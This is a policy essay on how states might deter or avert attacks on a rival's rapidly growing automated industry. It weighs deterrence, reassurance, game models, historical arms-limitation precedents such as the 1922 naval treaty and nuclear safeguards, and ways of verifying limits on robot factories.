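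### Making an attack fail

Mueller sorts the ways to avert a preventive attack into three groups: making it likely to fail, making it too harmful to the attacker, and making peace more attractive. A government can combine measures from these groups, but some work against one another.

A state can make an attack fail by defending its sites, hiding them, strengthening them, or building enough spare capacity to carry on without some of them. Mueller notes that the state must pay for most of this in advance, and that an enemy can attack whatever is left unprotected. He also warns that this approach does little against attacks that cost almost nothing, such as cyberattacks. A government may well try a hundred of these even if each has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of success, though it would not launch an invasion at those odds.

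Physical protection could work quite well for factories, because an industry spread over thousands of sites is already hard to stop. But protection slows growth, so a government that cared about its lead would be tempted to leave its factories exposed when its rival had the most reason to attack them.

Dispersing machines does not protect them from flaws in the software they share. Clark reports that researchers from Alias Robotics and the German security firm Think Awesome examined the G1, a humanoid robot made by the Chinese company Unitree, and found it sending sensor data to outside servers, apparently linked to China, without the user's explicit consent. Earlier research had found a backdoor in the company's Go1 robot dogs that let outsiders view their cameras. If a country's factory robots had a similar flaw, a rival might be able to count the working machines, or stop thousands of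 them at once.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) base their policy on surviving the transition to advanced AI. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways of countering new AI-enabled weapons quickly. The strategy draws on developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. It is meant to work whoever is ahead, so it doesn't require anyone to win the AI race or slow it down. Mazarr's proposal, "Resilient Equilibrium", is similar but adds formal promises by the United States and China not to attack each other's AI projects.

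Waiting out the danger makes most sense if it is temporary. A state could try to match its rival's new weapons for a few years while its own industry caught up. If it never caught up, the cost would keep growing, and by the time its rival's industry was 30 times larger, it might be unable to keep pace however much it spent. Mazarr's belief that AI will advance in many small steps is only partly reassuring, because an industry that doubles every year also grows gradually, by about 6 percent a month.

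### Making an attack costly

Threatening to retaliate is often cheaper than protecting everything, but the enemy has to believe the threat. Mueller thinks nuclear weapons probably discourage any large attack on American or Chinese AI infrastructure. If an attack does less than some uncertain level of damage, the threat of a nuclear response isn't believable, and a state needs to threaten smaller punishments instead.

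Threatening to retaliate in kind may not be enough to deter an attack. Rehman and colleagues observe that a state losing the AI race might willingly sacrifice its own AI projects to destroy its rival's better ones. With factories, an equal exchange could instead favor the state that is ahead. Suppose the rising state has 100 plants and its rival has 40. If each destroys 30 of the other's, the rising state goes from two and a half times its rival's size to seven times. But a rival with no automated industry would have nothing similar to lose, so the rising state would have to threaten something else.

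Where a state builds its factories also affects whether others believe its threats. Mueller mentions that placing likely targets near civilians makes escalation more likely, which may deter an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend building data centres away from civilians, because they want sabotage to remain possible without mass casualties. Automated plants need few workers and could be built far from towns. An attack on them would then kill fewer people, which might make the decision to attack easier.

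Threats work least well against an attacker who expects to remain unknown. Suppose an attack is worth 10 to the attacker and retaliation would cost it 40. The threat deters only if the attacker sees at least a one-in-four chance that the victim will identify it. Mueller thinks no state could bomb American AI sites anonymously, but sabotage, cyberattacks and assassinations are another matter. Delaney ranks the possible attacks on AI by severity, and most of them would achieve less against factories:

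| Form of attack | Could the attacker deny it? | Likely effect on automated industry |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | Often | Wide but probably brief, unless plants share software that is hard to repair |
| Sabotage by hired criminals or agents | Sometimes | Small, except at a chokepoint |
| Killing researchers | Sometimes | Slight once AI does most of the engineering |
| Conventional missile strikes | No | Depends on the share of capacity destroyed |
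| Nuclear strikes on particular sites | No | Severe, with a high risk of nuclear retaliation |
| A nuclear explosion high above the country | No | Damage to electronics and power grids over a huge area |

Mueller points out that attacks small enough to hide usually do limited harm. If the industry can repair itself, the attacker also has to strike repeatedly. A saboteur who attacks once a month, with a 10 percent chance of exposure each time, has only about a 28 percent chance of staying undetected for a year. Sabotage is easier to hide in the early years, because a country building factories in a hurry would have plenty of real fires and breakdowns. A government could also blame its rival for a real accident.

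### Making peace more attractive

The third approach is to give the rival something it would lose by attacking. Mueller includes it because a government weighs war against the future it expects without it, as Japan's did in 1941. Promises of future benefits are hard to believe, so he expects benefits to work best when they are continuous and depend on good behaviour.

Factories have an advantage over AI models here because their owner can share the output. A rising state could supply its rival with cheap robots and power equipment every month and stop deliveries if attacked. The rival could also use these machines to start its own growth, which would shrink the gap that frightened it. But Mueller warns that sharing technology can increase a rival's ability to attack as well as reduce its desire to.

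Patell and Guest identify two further problems with promises of restraint. First, a penalty that looks large today may become trivial as the economy of the state that made the promise grows. A $1 trillion forfeit would be about 3 percent of the output of a $30 trillion economy, roughly the size of America's, but only about 0.1 percent after that economy had doubled five times. Second, intentions can change. A rival may trust the present government and still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change the people who held it.

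Patell and Guest think that steps making domination difficult, which they call "foreclosure guarantees", would help more than promises not to attempt it. In the case of factories, a rising state might leave the only plants that make some essential robot part in its rival's territory. This guarantee would be strong until the rising state could build replacements, which might not take very long. It would also give up the protection that Mueller's first approach is meant to provide. Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make believable if everyone knows the United States will gain the power to dominate, and more feasible if its rivals are unsure whether it will and what it aims to do.

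### Game models of the race

Researchers have recently built several models of what two governments would do if each chose its best response to the other. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that choose once, at the same time, between a normal pace and a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risks. Exactly one of them develops AGI. If the advantage of being first outweighs the added risk, both speed up. If it doesn't, they may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. The model helps explain why countries race even when both would prefer to slow down together. It can't be used to predict whether one would attack the other, because neither country has that option.

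*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as able to sabotage each other. Cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but both choose sabotage. To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose each country gets 3 if neither sabotages the other and 1 if both do. If only one does, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Each country then gets one more by sabotaging, whatever the other does.

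Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and pre-emptive strikes to the model, and finds that each makes competition worse. The result for repeated rounds is surprising, because repetition often helps cooperation. In the example, two countries could keep the peace by threatening to answer one act of sabotage with sabotage forever, provided that they valued each round at least a third as much as the one before. That threat is less credible if the victim may soon be too weak to carry it out, as might happen in a contest over fast-growing industry. Root finds conditions for cooperation when the model includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse of AI or loss of control over it. Robot factories might not create as strong a common interest, because they mainly endanger whichever country has fewer of them.

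The conclusions depend on payoffs that nobody has measured. If every act of sabotage also reduced the saboteur's payoff by 2, because of retaliation or lost trade, attacking would no longer be either country's best choice in the example. Models like these can show which beliefs would be enough to produce an attack and which changes in payoffs would prevent one, but not how likely any real government is to hold those beliefs.

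RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) comes closest to the case of factories. It simulates a leader and a follower under a wide range of assumptions, and finds that the leader can pull away without self-improving AI if it reinvests its gains in infrastructure or learns from using its own products. The follower catches up in simulations where technology spreads or new investment takes time to have an effect. In the others, a modest lead grows into extreme dominance.

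A small difference can decide which of these happens. Suppose reinvestment adds 30 percent to a leader's advantage each year. If the follower's copying removes 40 percent a year, an advantage of 10 percent shrinks to about 6 percent in five years. The same advantage grows to 25 percent if copying removes only 10 percent. Governments would have trouble telling these two situations apart in the first year or two, when the advantage had barely changed.

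The simulations show that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small than by trying to stop the leader later. This is consistent with the calculation that favors bombing the leader's factories early, but it applies equally to the follower building its own early. A follower that can still start its own industrial growth would risk far less by doing so than by attacking.

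## Agreed limits on production and how to check them

A follower that cannot start its own industrial growth in time might still accept a deal that limits the leader's. In Powell's model, the rising state can offer its rival only a larger share of the prize. In *Bargaining over power*, Chadefaux (2011) objects that governments also bargain over sources of their strength, such as weapons, bases and territory. If a rising state gives up some of its future strength, its rival need not trust a promise of restraint, because the rising state will lack the power to break it.

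In Chadefaux's model, two states divide a prize in each of two periods, and can also divide the resources that determine their chances of winning a war. Suppose, for example, that the prize is worth 1 in each period, both states value the second period at 90 percent of the first, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, whoever won. The rising state would have a 0.3 chance of winning a war in the first period and a 0.8 chance in the second.

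| Outcome | Declining state gets | Rising state gets |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 1.23 | 0.47 |
| Peace, with the whole first prize going to the declining state | 1.09 | 0.81 |
| The same, but the rising state also gives up enough to hold its later chance at 0.6 | 1.27 | 0.63 |

The declining state does better by attacking unless there is a limit on power, which makes both states prefer peace. Chadefaux proves that such an agreed limit exists in the model however large or fast the shift in power would otherwise be.

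The proof assumes that each state can see what the other has given up, and that neither can take it back before the next round of bargaining. A real limit would therefore have to be visible, hard to reverse and enforceable. States also cannot hand over some sources of strength, such as experience or morale. Chadefaux thinks this matters less than it seems, because such qualities win wars only in combination with material things. Similarly, the owner of the software that runs a robot factory can't credibly give it up, since copies are easy to hide, but the software produces nothing without machines.

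A harder problem is that factories provide wealth as well as power. Chadefaux finds that when states bargain over something that also determines who would win a war, war becomes possible again if they value the future differently. A rising state that cares less about the future will refuse the large concessions its rival needs today. He doubts, for example, that China would slow its economy just to reassure its neighbours.

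### Battleships

After the First World War, Britain had the largest navy, but the United States had the larger economy and planned a fleet "second to none". Japan was also building fast. In February 1922 these three countries, with France and Italy, signed the Washington Naval Treaty. Under the text published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), the United States and Britain could each replace their old battleships and battlecruisers with up to 525,000 tons of new ones, Japan with 315,000, and France and Italy with 175,000 each. None of these new ships could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches, and with a few exceptions no signatory could start building one for ten years.

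The treaty made the cuts hard to reverse. A navy had to strip each surplus ship of its guns, ammunition and other fighting equipment within six months, and sink it, break it up or turn it into a target within 18. By Chadefaux's count, the United States destroyed 15 existing ships and 11 unfinished ones.

The treaty had no inspectors. Governments told one another when they began a replacement ship, how large it would be and when they finished it. Spies and newspapers could check these reports, because a battleship spent years under construction in an open shipyard.

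Japan accepted a limit of three-fifths of the American tonnage only after the United States and Britain agreed not to add fortifications on many of their Pacific islands, according to an article from the U.S. Naval Institute. Without forward bases, an American fleet would have been weaker by the time it reached Japanese waters.

The limits seemed to work very well for about five years. But the treaty did not cap the total number of cruisers, so the navies competed to build more of those instead. Talks on cruisers failed in 1927 and succeeded in 1930, when Japan's prime minister, Osachi Hamaguchi, accepted a compromise against fierce opposition from the navy's chief of staff. A gunman shot him soon afterwards, and he later died of the wound. By 1935 opponents of the treaties dominated the Japanese navy. Japan demanded a fleet as large as the American and British ones, and its delegates walked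 out of the talks in January 1936.

Governments in the 1920s had also believed that spending less on warships would help them economically, but by the mid-1930s they were finding that building warships could revive their economies. A limit on automated industry would face this difficulty from the start, because it would make its members poorer every year it lasted.

The treaty probably suited Japan better than its admirals thought. It restrained American shipbuilding while American industry was far larger than Japan's, and many Japanese who lived through the war later concluded that their country had grown relatively stronger under it. But the treaty did not limit shipyards or steelworks, so once its limits ended, the United States could order the ships that so alarmed Japan in 1941.

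### German industry after 1945

The Allies went further in occupied Germany, where they limited the factories themselves. *Revised Plan for Level of Industry in the Anglo-American Zones* (German History in Documents and Images, 1947) describes a plan of March 1946 under which Germany would keep enough industry to produce 55 percent of its 1938 output. It could have capacity for 7.5 million tons of steel a year but make only 5.8 million. It could make machine tools worth 11.4 percent of its 1938 production, and no aluminium or magnesium.

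The United States and Britain abandoned these figures in their own zones after 17 months. They allowed those zones alone 10.7 million tons of steel and raised the limit on passenger cars from 40,000 to 160,000. Under the old limits, western Germany could not earn enough from exports to pay for its food. The rest of Europe could not recover without German goods, so the limits also hurt countries they were meant to protect.

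The Allies could check compliance closely because their troops occupied the country. In 1949 they set up a Military Security Board led by three senior officers, with divisions for military, industrial and scientific matters and its own inspection commissions, according to a telegram published by the U.S. State Department. A government that had not lost a war would probably not accept a similar arrangement.

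By April 1951 the Allies were more worried about the Soviet Union than about Germany. The UK Foreign Office's *Agreement Concerning Industrial Controls* (1951) kept a limit of 11.1 million tons of steel a year, but exempted steel that would help the western defence effort. Companies still needed a licence to add capacity in steel, shipbuilding, synthetic fuel or precision ball bearings. The UK Cabinet's *Control of German Industry* (1951), in which the foreign secretary had sent the terms to his colleagues, describes a kind of register for certain machine tools. Their makers would no longer need a licence but would have to declare what they produced and where it was going.

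Limits on production are easier to reverse than limits on capacity. Under the 1946 plan, Germany could have raised its steel output by 29 percent without building anything. Dismantling a plant has longer-lasting effects. The Allies had largely stopped dismantling plants by November 1949, according to German History in Documents and Images' *The Petersberg Agreement* (1949), but they continued at one large site in Salzgitter until January 1951. They removed the entire steelworks, and the site produced no steel until mid-1953, according to Salzgitter AG's *History of the Salzgitter plant*. An automated industry might replace a plant much faster, so dismantling one would reassure a rival for less time.

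### Coal and steel

France wanted some control over German heavy industry that would outlast the occupation. CVCE's *Agreement for an International Authority for the Ruhr* (1949) sets out a first attempt, under which Germany would no longer have exclusive control over the coal, coke and steel of its main industrial region, and other countries would get access to them on fair terms.

The European Coal and Steel Community, founded by treaty in 1951, applied the same rules to France and Germany, as well as to Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. The French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, had said that pooling these industries would make war "not only unthinkable but materially impossible". The Community's High Authority monitored the industries and could impose fines. It had no police or troops, but Chadefaux argues that monitoring was valuable even without them. France would have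 had early warning of any diversion, and the rules were precise enough that a sustained breach would have looked deliberate.

The Community probably lasted its full 50 years mainly because, unlike the earlier limits, it let German industry grow. Its survival doesn't show that it kept the peace. American troops were stationed in Germany throughout, France and Germany both feared the Soviet Union, and members also expected to profit from the trade the Community allowed. A similar body would have to do much more to keep the peace between two rivals with no common enemy or outside protector.

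### Nuclear safeguards

Nuclear safeguards come closest to a working system for checking an industry with both civilian and military uses. Governments declare their nuclear material, and IAEA inspectors compare the records with their own measurements and put seals and cameras on stores and equipment. How quickly the agency aims to detect missing material depends on how soon the owner could make a bomb from it. Its traditional goal is to notice within a month if enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for one bomb goes missing. For natural or low-enriched uranium, which would need much more processing, the goal is to notice within a year.

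Most countries accept the system because they want nuclear power more than nuclear weapons, and because their neighbours accept it too. It works best at sites that governments have declared and allow inspectors to visit. Iraq hid a large programme from inspectors in the 1980s, and inspectors lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after the 2025 strikes. Members can also leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice, as North Korea did in 2003, three years before it tested a bomb.

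| Precedent | What it limited | How others checked | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | Large warships, but not shipyards | Declarations, spies, newspapers | Expired at the end of 1936 after Japan withdrew |
| Allied controls in Germany | Steel, machine tools and other industries | Inspectors backed by an occupying army | Loosened repeatedly from 1947 |
| Coal and Steel Community | How members ran two industries, not their growth | A joint authority with power to fine | Lasted until 2002 |
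| Nuclear safeguards | Military use of nuclear material | Inspections, material accounts, cameras | Still in force, with several serious breaches |

### Five designs for automated industry

No government has proposed a treaty on automated production capacity, so any design for one is hypothetical. The table compares several designs, using two countries that each start with an output of 1. The leader could double its output every year, while its rival grows at 3 percent a year unless it gets help.

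| Agreement | Leader's income after five years | Rival's income after five years | Ratio of capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 1.2 | 28 |
| Leader may double only every three years | 3.2 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| Limit on weapons production only | 32 | 1.2 | 28 |
| Leader may have at most twice its rival's capacity | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2 |
| The same, but the rival gets the technology after a year | 32 | 16 | 1.9 |
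| Rival owns a fifth of the leader's industry | 26 | 7.6 | 28 |

A cap on growth or on the number of robots reassures the rival most and requires nothing of it in return. But in the fifth year the leader loses nine-tenths of what it could have produced, and the loss keeps growing. Its companies, and anyone hoping for cheaper goods or medicines, would oppose the cap. The number of robots is also a poor measure of capacity. If new robots worked twice as fast as old ones, a country could double its production by replacing the old ones, without increasing the total number. The Washington negotiators faced a similar problem, so they limited the size of ships and guns as well as total tonnage.

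Limiting only weapons would leave civilian growth alone, which would avoid a main obstacle that Vaynman and Volpe identify to limits on dual-use technology, that governments want the civilian uses. The leader would give up almost nothing by signing, but its rival would have good reason to refuse, because the leader could quickly switch civilian factories to weapons. Suppose each side may make 1 unit of weapons a year, and the leader's factories can produce 32 units a year in total. If the leader switched half of them to weapons, it would exceed its yearly limit in less than a month.

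Under matched growth, neither side's capacity may exceed a fixed multiple of the other's. How much growth the leader gives up then depends on how fast its rival can grow. If the leader keeps its technology to itself, it has to stop growing almost as soon as it reaches the limit. If it shares, both can keep doubling. The leader therefore benefits from helping its rival catch up, which is unusual among arms agreements. If each side's chance of winning equals its share of capacity, as in the earlier illustration, a ratio of two still raises the leader's chance from 0.50 to 0.67. A limit of one and a half would hold it to 0.60, and attack would then be worthwhile only if war destroyed less than about 9 percent of the prize. The leader's armed forces would probably object to giving a rival the means to build weapons, and a leader that expected to stay ahead would see little reason to give up the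 rest of its lead.

Sharing ownership or output would make the rival much richer without slowing anyone down. It would also give the rival something to lose by attacking, which is part of Mueller's strategy of reassurance. But owning shares would not give the rival control of the factories, and the leader could stop paying once it was strong enough. The rival would be safer if it took its payments in machines and used them to build its own industry. Citizens in the leading country might resent paying a fifth of their new wealth to an adversary, even if they were still 26 times richer than before.

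In the last design, the two countries share control of a part that every robot needs. They might agree, for example, that a jointly run company would make all the precision bearings for robots and sell them in agreed proportions. Inspectors could then watch a few plants instead of thousands, and the quota on bearings would set how fast the two industries grew. The output both sides gave up would depend on the quota and on how much efficiency they lost by not having competing suppliers. A state that already controlled the part would probably refuse to share it, while one that didn't would worry about losing its supply in a crisis and might secretly build a replacement. The agreement would be strongest for parts whose factories take years to build, such as the most advanced chips.

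### Why a leader might refuse

The leader has the least reason to sign when its growth most threatens its rival. Suppose that the leader cares only about its output in five years, and that a war would leave it with nothing. It would then accept the growth cap shown in the table only if it thought war was at least 90 percent likely without the cap. This exaggerates the difficulty, since people value their survival more than additional factories, but a moderate risk of war might well not be enough to persuade the leader to sign.

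*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers a more modest agreement between the United States and China. Each would tell the other before starting a very large AI training run and let the other check, but neither would have to stop. Similar rules for factories might require a government to announce large plants before building them, much as navies announced new ships after 1922. Daley thinks advance warning is worth having if both sides expect to keep developing AI and neither expects a small lead to last. A leader that expected a short lead to become a permanent monopoly would refuse even this agreement, and Daley points out that good verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint.

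Rivals may find it easier to see reasons for signing before anyone knows who will lead. In 1922 the United States could not be sure that Congress would keep paying for a huge fleet, and President Harding had political reasons for wanting a conference. Vaynman argues in a 2026 book that domestic political change, such as a new leader or unrest, can make arms control possible. Rivals that used to rely on informal understandings may add a lightly checked agreement as a hedge, while those that expected to be deceived may risk an agreement with intensive inspections.

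Domestic politics can also destroy an agreement. Chadefaux points out that a government that gives up power for the sake of peace can look like a traitor at home, and he cites Hamaguchi's fate as an example.

### Countries outside the agreement

A state that limits itself to satisfy one rival also becomes weaker against everyone else. Chadefaux shows that this can make war rational again, even when two states can bargain over power. The danger increases with the number of other countries the rising state must face.

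A third country could overtake both signatories in industrial capacity. If it starts with a tenth of each signatory's capacity and doubles every year, while they may double only every three years, it would catch up in about five years. The signatories might invite it to join, but it would have reason to hold out for a higher limit.

The naval treaties dealt with outsiders in two ways. The 1922 treaty forbade its members to sell warships to other countries or to build ships for them above the agreed size. The London treaty of 1936 had escalator clauses (Naval Gazing, 2019), which let members exceed the limits if an outsider did. An agreement on automated industry could likewise ban exports of complete sets of self-reproducing machines, and release its members from its limits if an outsider's industry grew too large. But an export ban would be hard to maintain, because the machines would be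 ordinary commercial goods. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development (2025)* suggests a shared export-control list for AI chips and their main components, with licences from an international authority, but says such controls seem hard to protect against a member that later decides to break them.

### Checking what factories do

Recent research on AI agreements draws heavily on older treaties. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological technology and on exports, including cases in which members broke the rules. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) reviews how governments have monitored treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, treaties limiting American and Soviet nuclear arms, and nuclear test bans. Most proposals from the research on AI agreements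 concern computing, because advanced AI chips are few and valuable compared with robots or machine tools.

The most demanding of these proposals is a draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Inspectors would continuously check chips in declared data centres, partly by measuring their power use, heat and network traffic. If inspectors could not rule out banned work, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would keep checking that they stayed off. The notes to the draft cite the IAEA's growing use of round-the-clock surveillance as evidence that such monitoring is practical. Like an attack on AI development, the treaty's ban would probably delay automated industry too.

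A later treaty would need different rules. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes modifying chips to be useful only for running finished AI models, not for training new ones. That would slow the development of better AI, but an existing automated industry could keep growing, because its robots would need little more than the ability to run finished models.

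| Method | What exists in late 2026 | What is only a proposal or an idea |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections on site | IAEA visits, seals and cameras at nuclear sites | Permanent inspectors at AI data centres; any treaty inspections of robot factories |
| Power and heat | Outside estimates from satellite images | Meters that report to an international body |
| Material accounts | Accounts for uranium and plutonium; ordinary trade statistics for metals | Treaty accounts for magnets, bearings or copper |
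| Registries | Sales counts for robots | An international register of chip owners and locations, or of robots |
| Software | Companies' own records of updates and use | Tamper-evident records that outsiders can check without seeing secrets |

Accounts of bulk materials could show whether a whole industry was growing faster than allowed, but not whether every robot had been counted. China makes about a billion tonnes of steel a year, so an error of 0.1% would be a million tonnes, the weight of about 17 million 60-kilogram humanoid robots. Accounts of a rare part that every robot needed would be much more precise, provided nobody found a substitute.

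A registry would give each robot or machine tool a number and an address, and inspectors could check a sample of plants against it. If one plant in a hundred had unregistered robots, visits to 300 plants chosen at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one such plant. But if a government had concentrated its secret production in one of 56,000 plants, roughly the number of Chinese factories that meet the "smart factory" standard, the same 300 visits would have only about a 1 in 190 chance of finding it. Random checks work well against widespread cheating, but inspectors would need intelligence reports to find a single secret site.

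Software could report how many robots were running and what they made. It might also enforce a limit, if robots stopped when their permission to operate expired. No government would readily let a rival control these permissions, since the rival could then shut down the country's industry in a crisis. Even under joint control, the system would be a tempting target for hackers.

Remote monitoring, like inspection, can help a rival plan an attack. For instance, records of a factory's power use could show which substation to bomb. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that, for this reason, new technology does not always make arms control easier. Daley wants inspectors to collect only what they need to judge compliance, and the inspected country to be able to confirm what they collected and kept. Researchers have measured and reduced leaks of unneeded information in six limited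 tasks, but nobody has shown that this would work across a whole system against a determined government.

Governments make a political decision about how much certainty is enough. In early 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year to check a ban on all nuclear tests, while the Americans wanted seven. Neither number came from a scientific calculation. The two governments could not agree, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspections. Daley expects a vicious circle with AI in which fear of spying leads a government to restrict access, the remaining doubt helps opponents at home to demand more proof, and demands for more access increase the fear of spying. He wants the two sides to test methods of checking together before they negotiate. Scientists did this for the nuclear test ban, but it took them two decades.

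### How quickly a cheat could get ahead

A breakout is rapid growth beyond an agreed limit before other parties can detect it and respond. How far a cheat gets depends on how long the others take. The following figures are an illustration, not a forecast:

| Doubling time | Growth in six undetected months | Growth if detection and response take a year | Time needed to grow by half |
|---|---|---|---|
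| 2 years | 1.2 times | 1.4 times | 14 months |
| 1 year | 1.4 times | 2 times | 7 months |
| 3 months | 4 times | 16 times | 7 to 8 weeks |
| 1 month | 64 times | 4,096 times | 18 days |

With yearly doubling, inspections every three months might be frequent enough, as long as the parties could settle a dispute in another three. With monthly doubling, a violation would grow 64-fold in those six months, so the parties would have to detect it and respond within days. Monthly doubling is much faster than most estimates for robot-run factories, but an agreement that worked in the early years could become useless if growth sped up. Its members would need to agree to shorten their deadlines as doubling times fell, before the original deadlines became too long.

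The table assumes that a country's whole industry breaks the limit at once, which others would probably notice from its power use. A secret industry would start much smaller. If it began with 1 percent of the declared industry's capacity and doubled every year, it would take 6.6 years to catch up, even if the declared industry did not grow. If it doubled every month, it would take less than seven months.

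Idle factories, like the spare steelworks that Germany could keep under the 1946 plan, would allow a much faster breakout because their owner would only have to turn them on. Civilian plants that can switch to making weapons pose the same problem, so governments would have to watch for changes in what factories make as well as in how many there are.

Detecting a violation helps only if the other side can respond effectively. Daley suggests escalating responses, such as extra inspections followed by loss of market access. A country whose industry doubled every few months might soon be able to ignore lost trade. Releasing the other members from their limits, the remedy in the 1936 naval treaty, would work better against such a country, but only if they could start growing as fast. With yearly doubling, a rival that started growing six months after the cheat would stay behind by a factor of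 1.4. A rival that could not grow as fast would fall further behind every month and would again have to consider bombing the factories.
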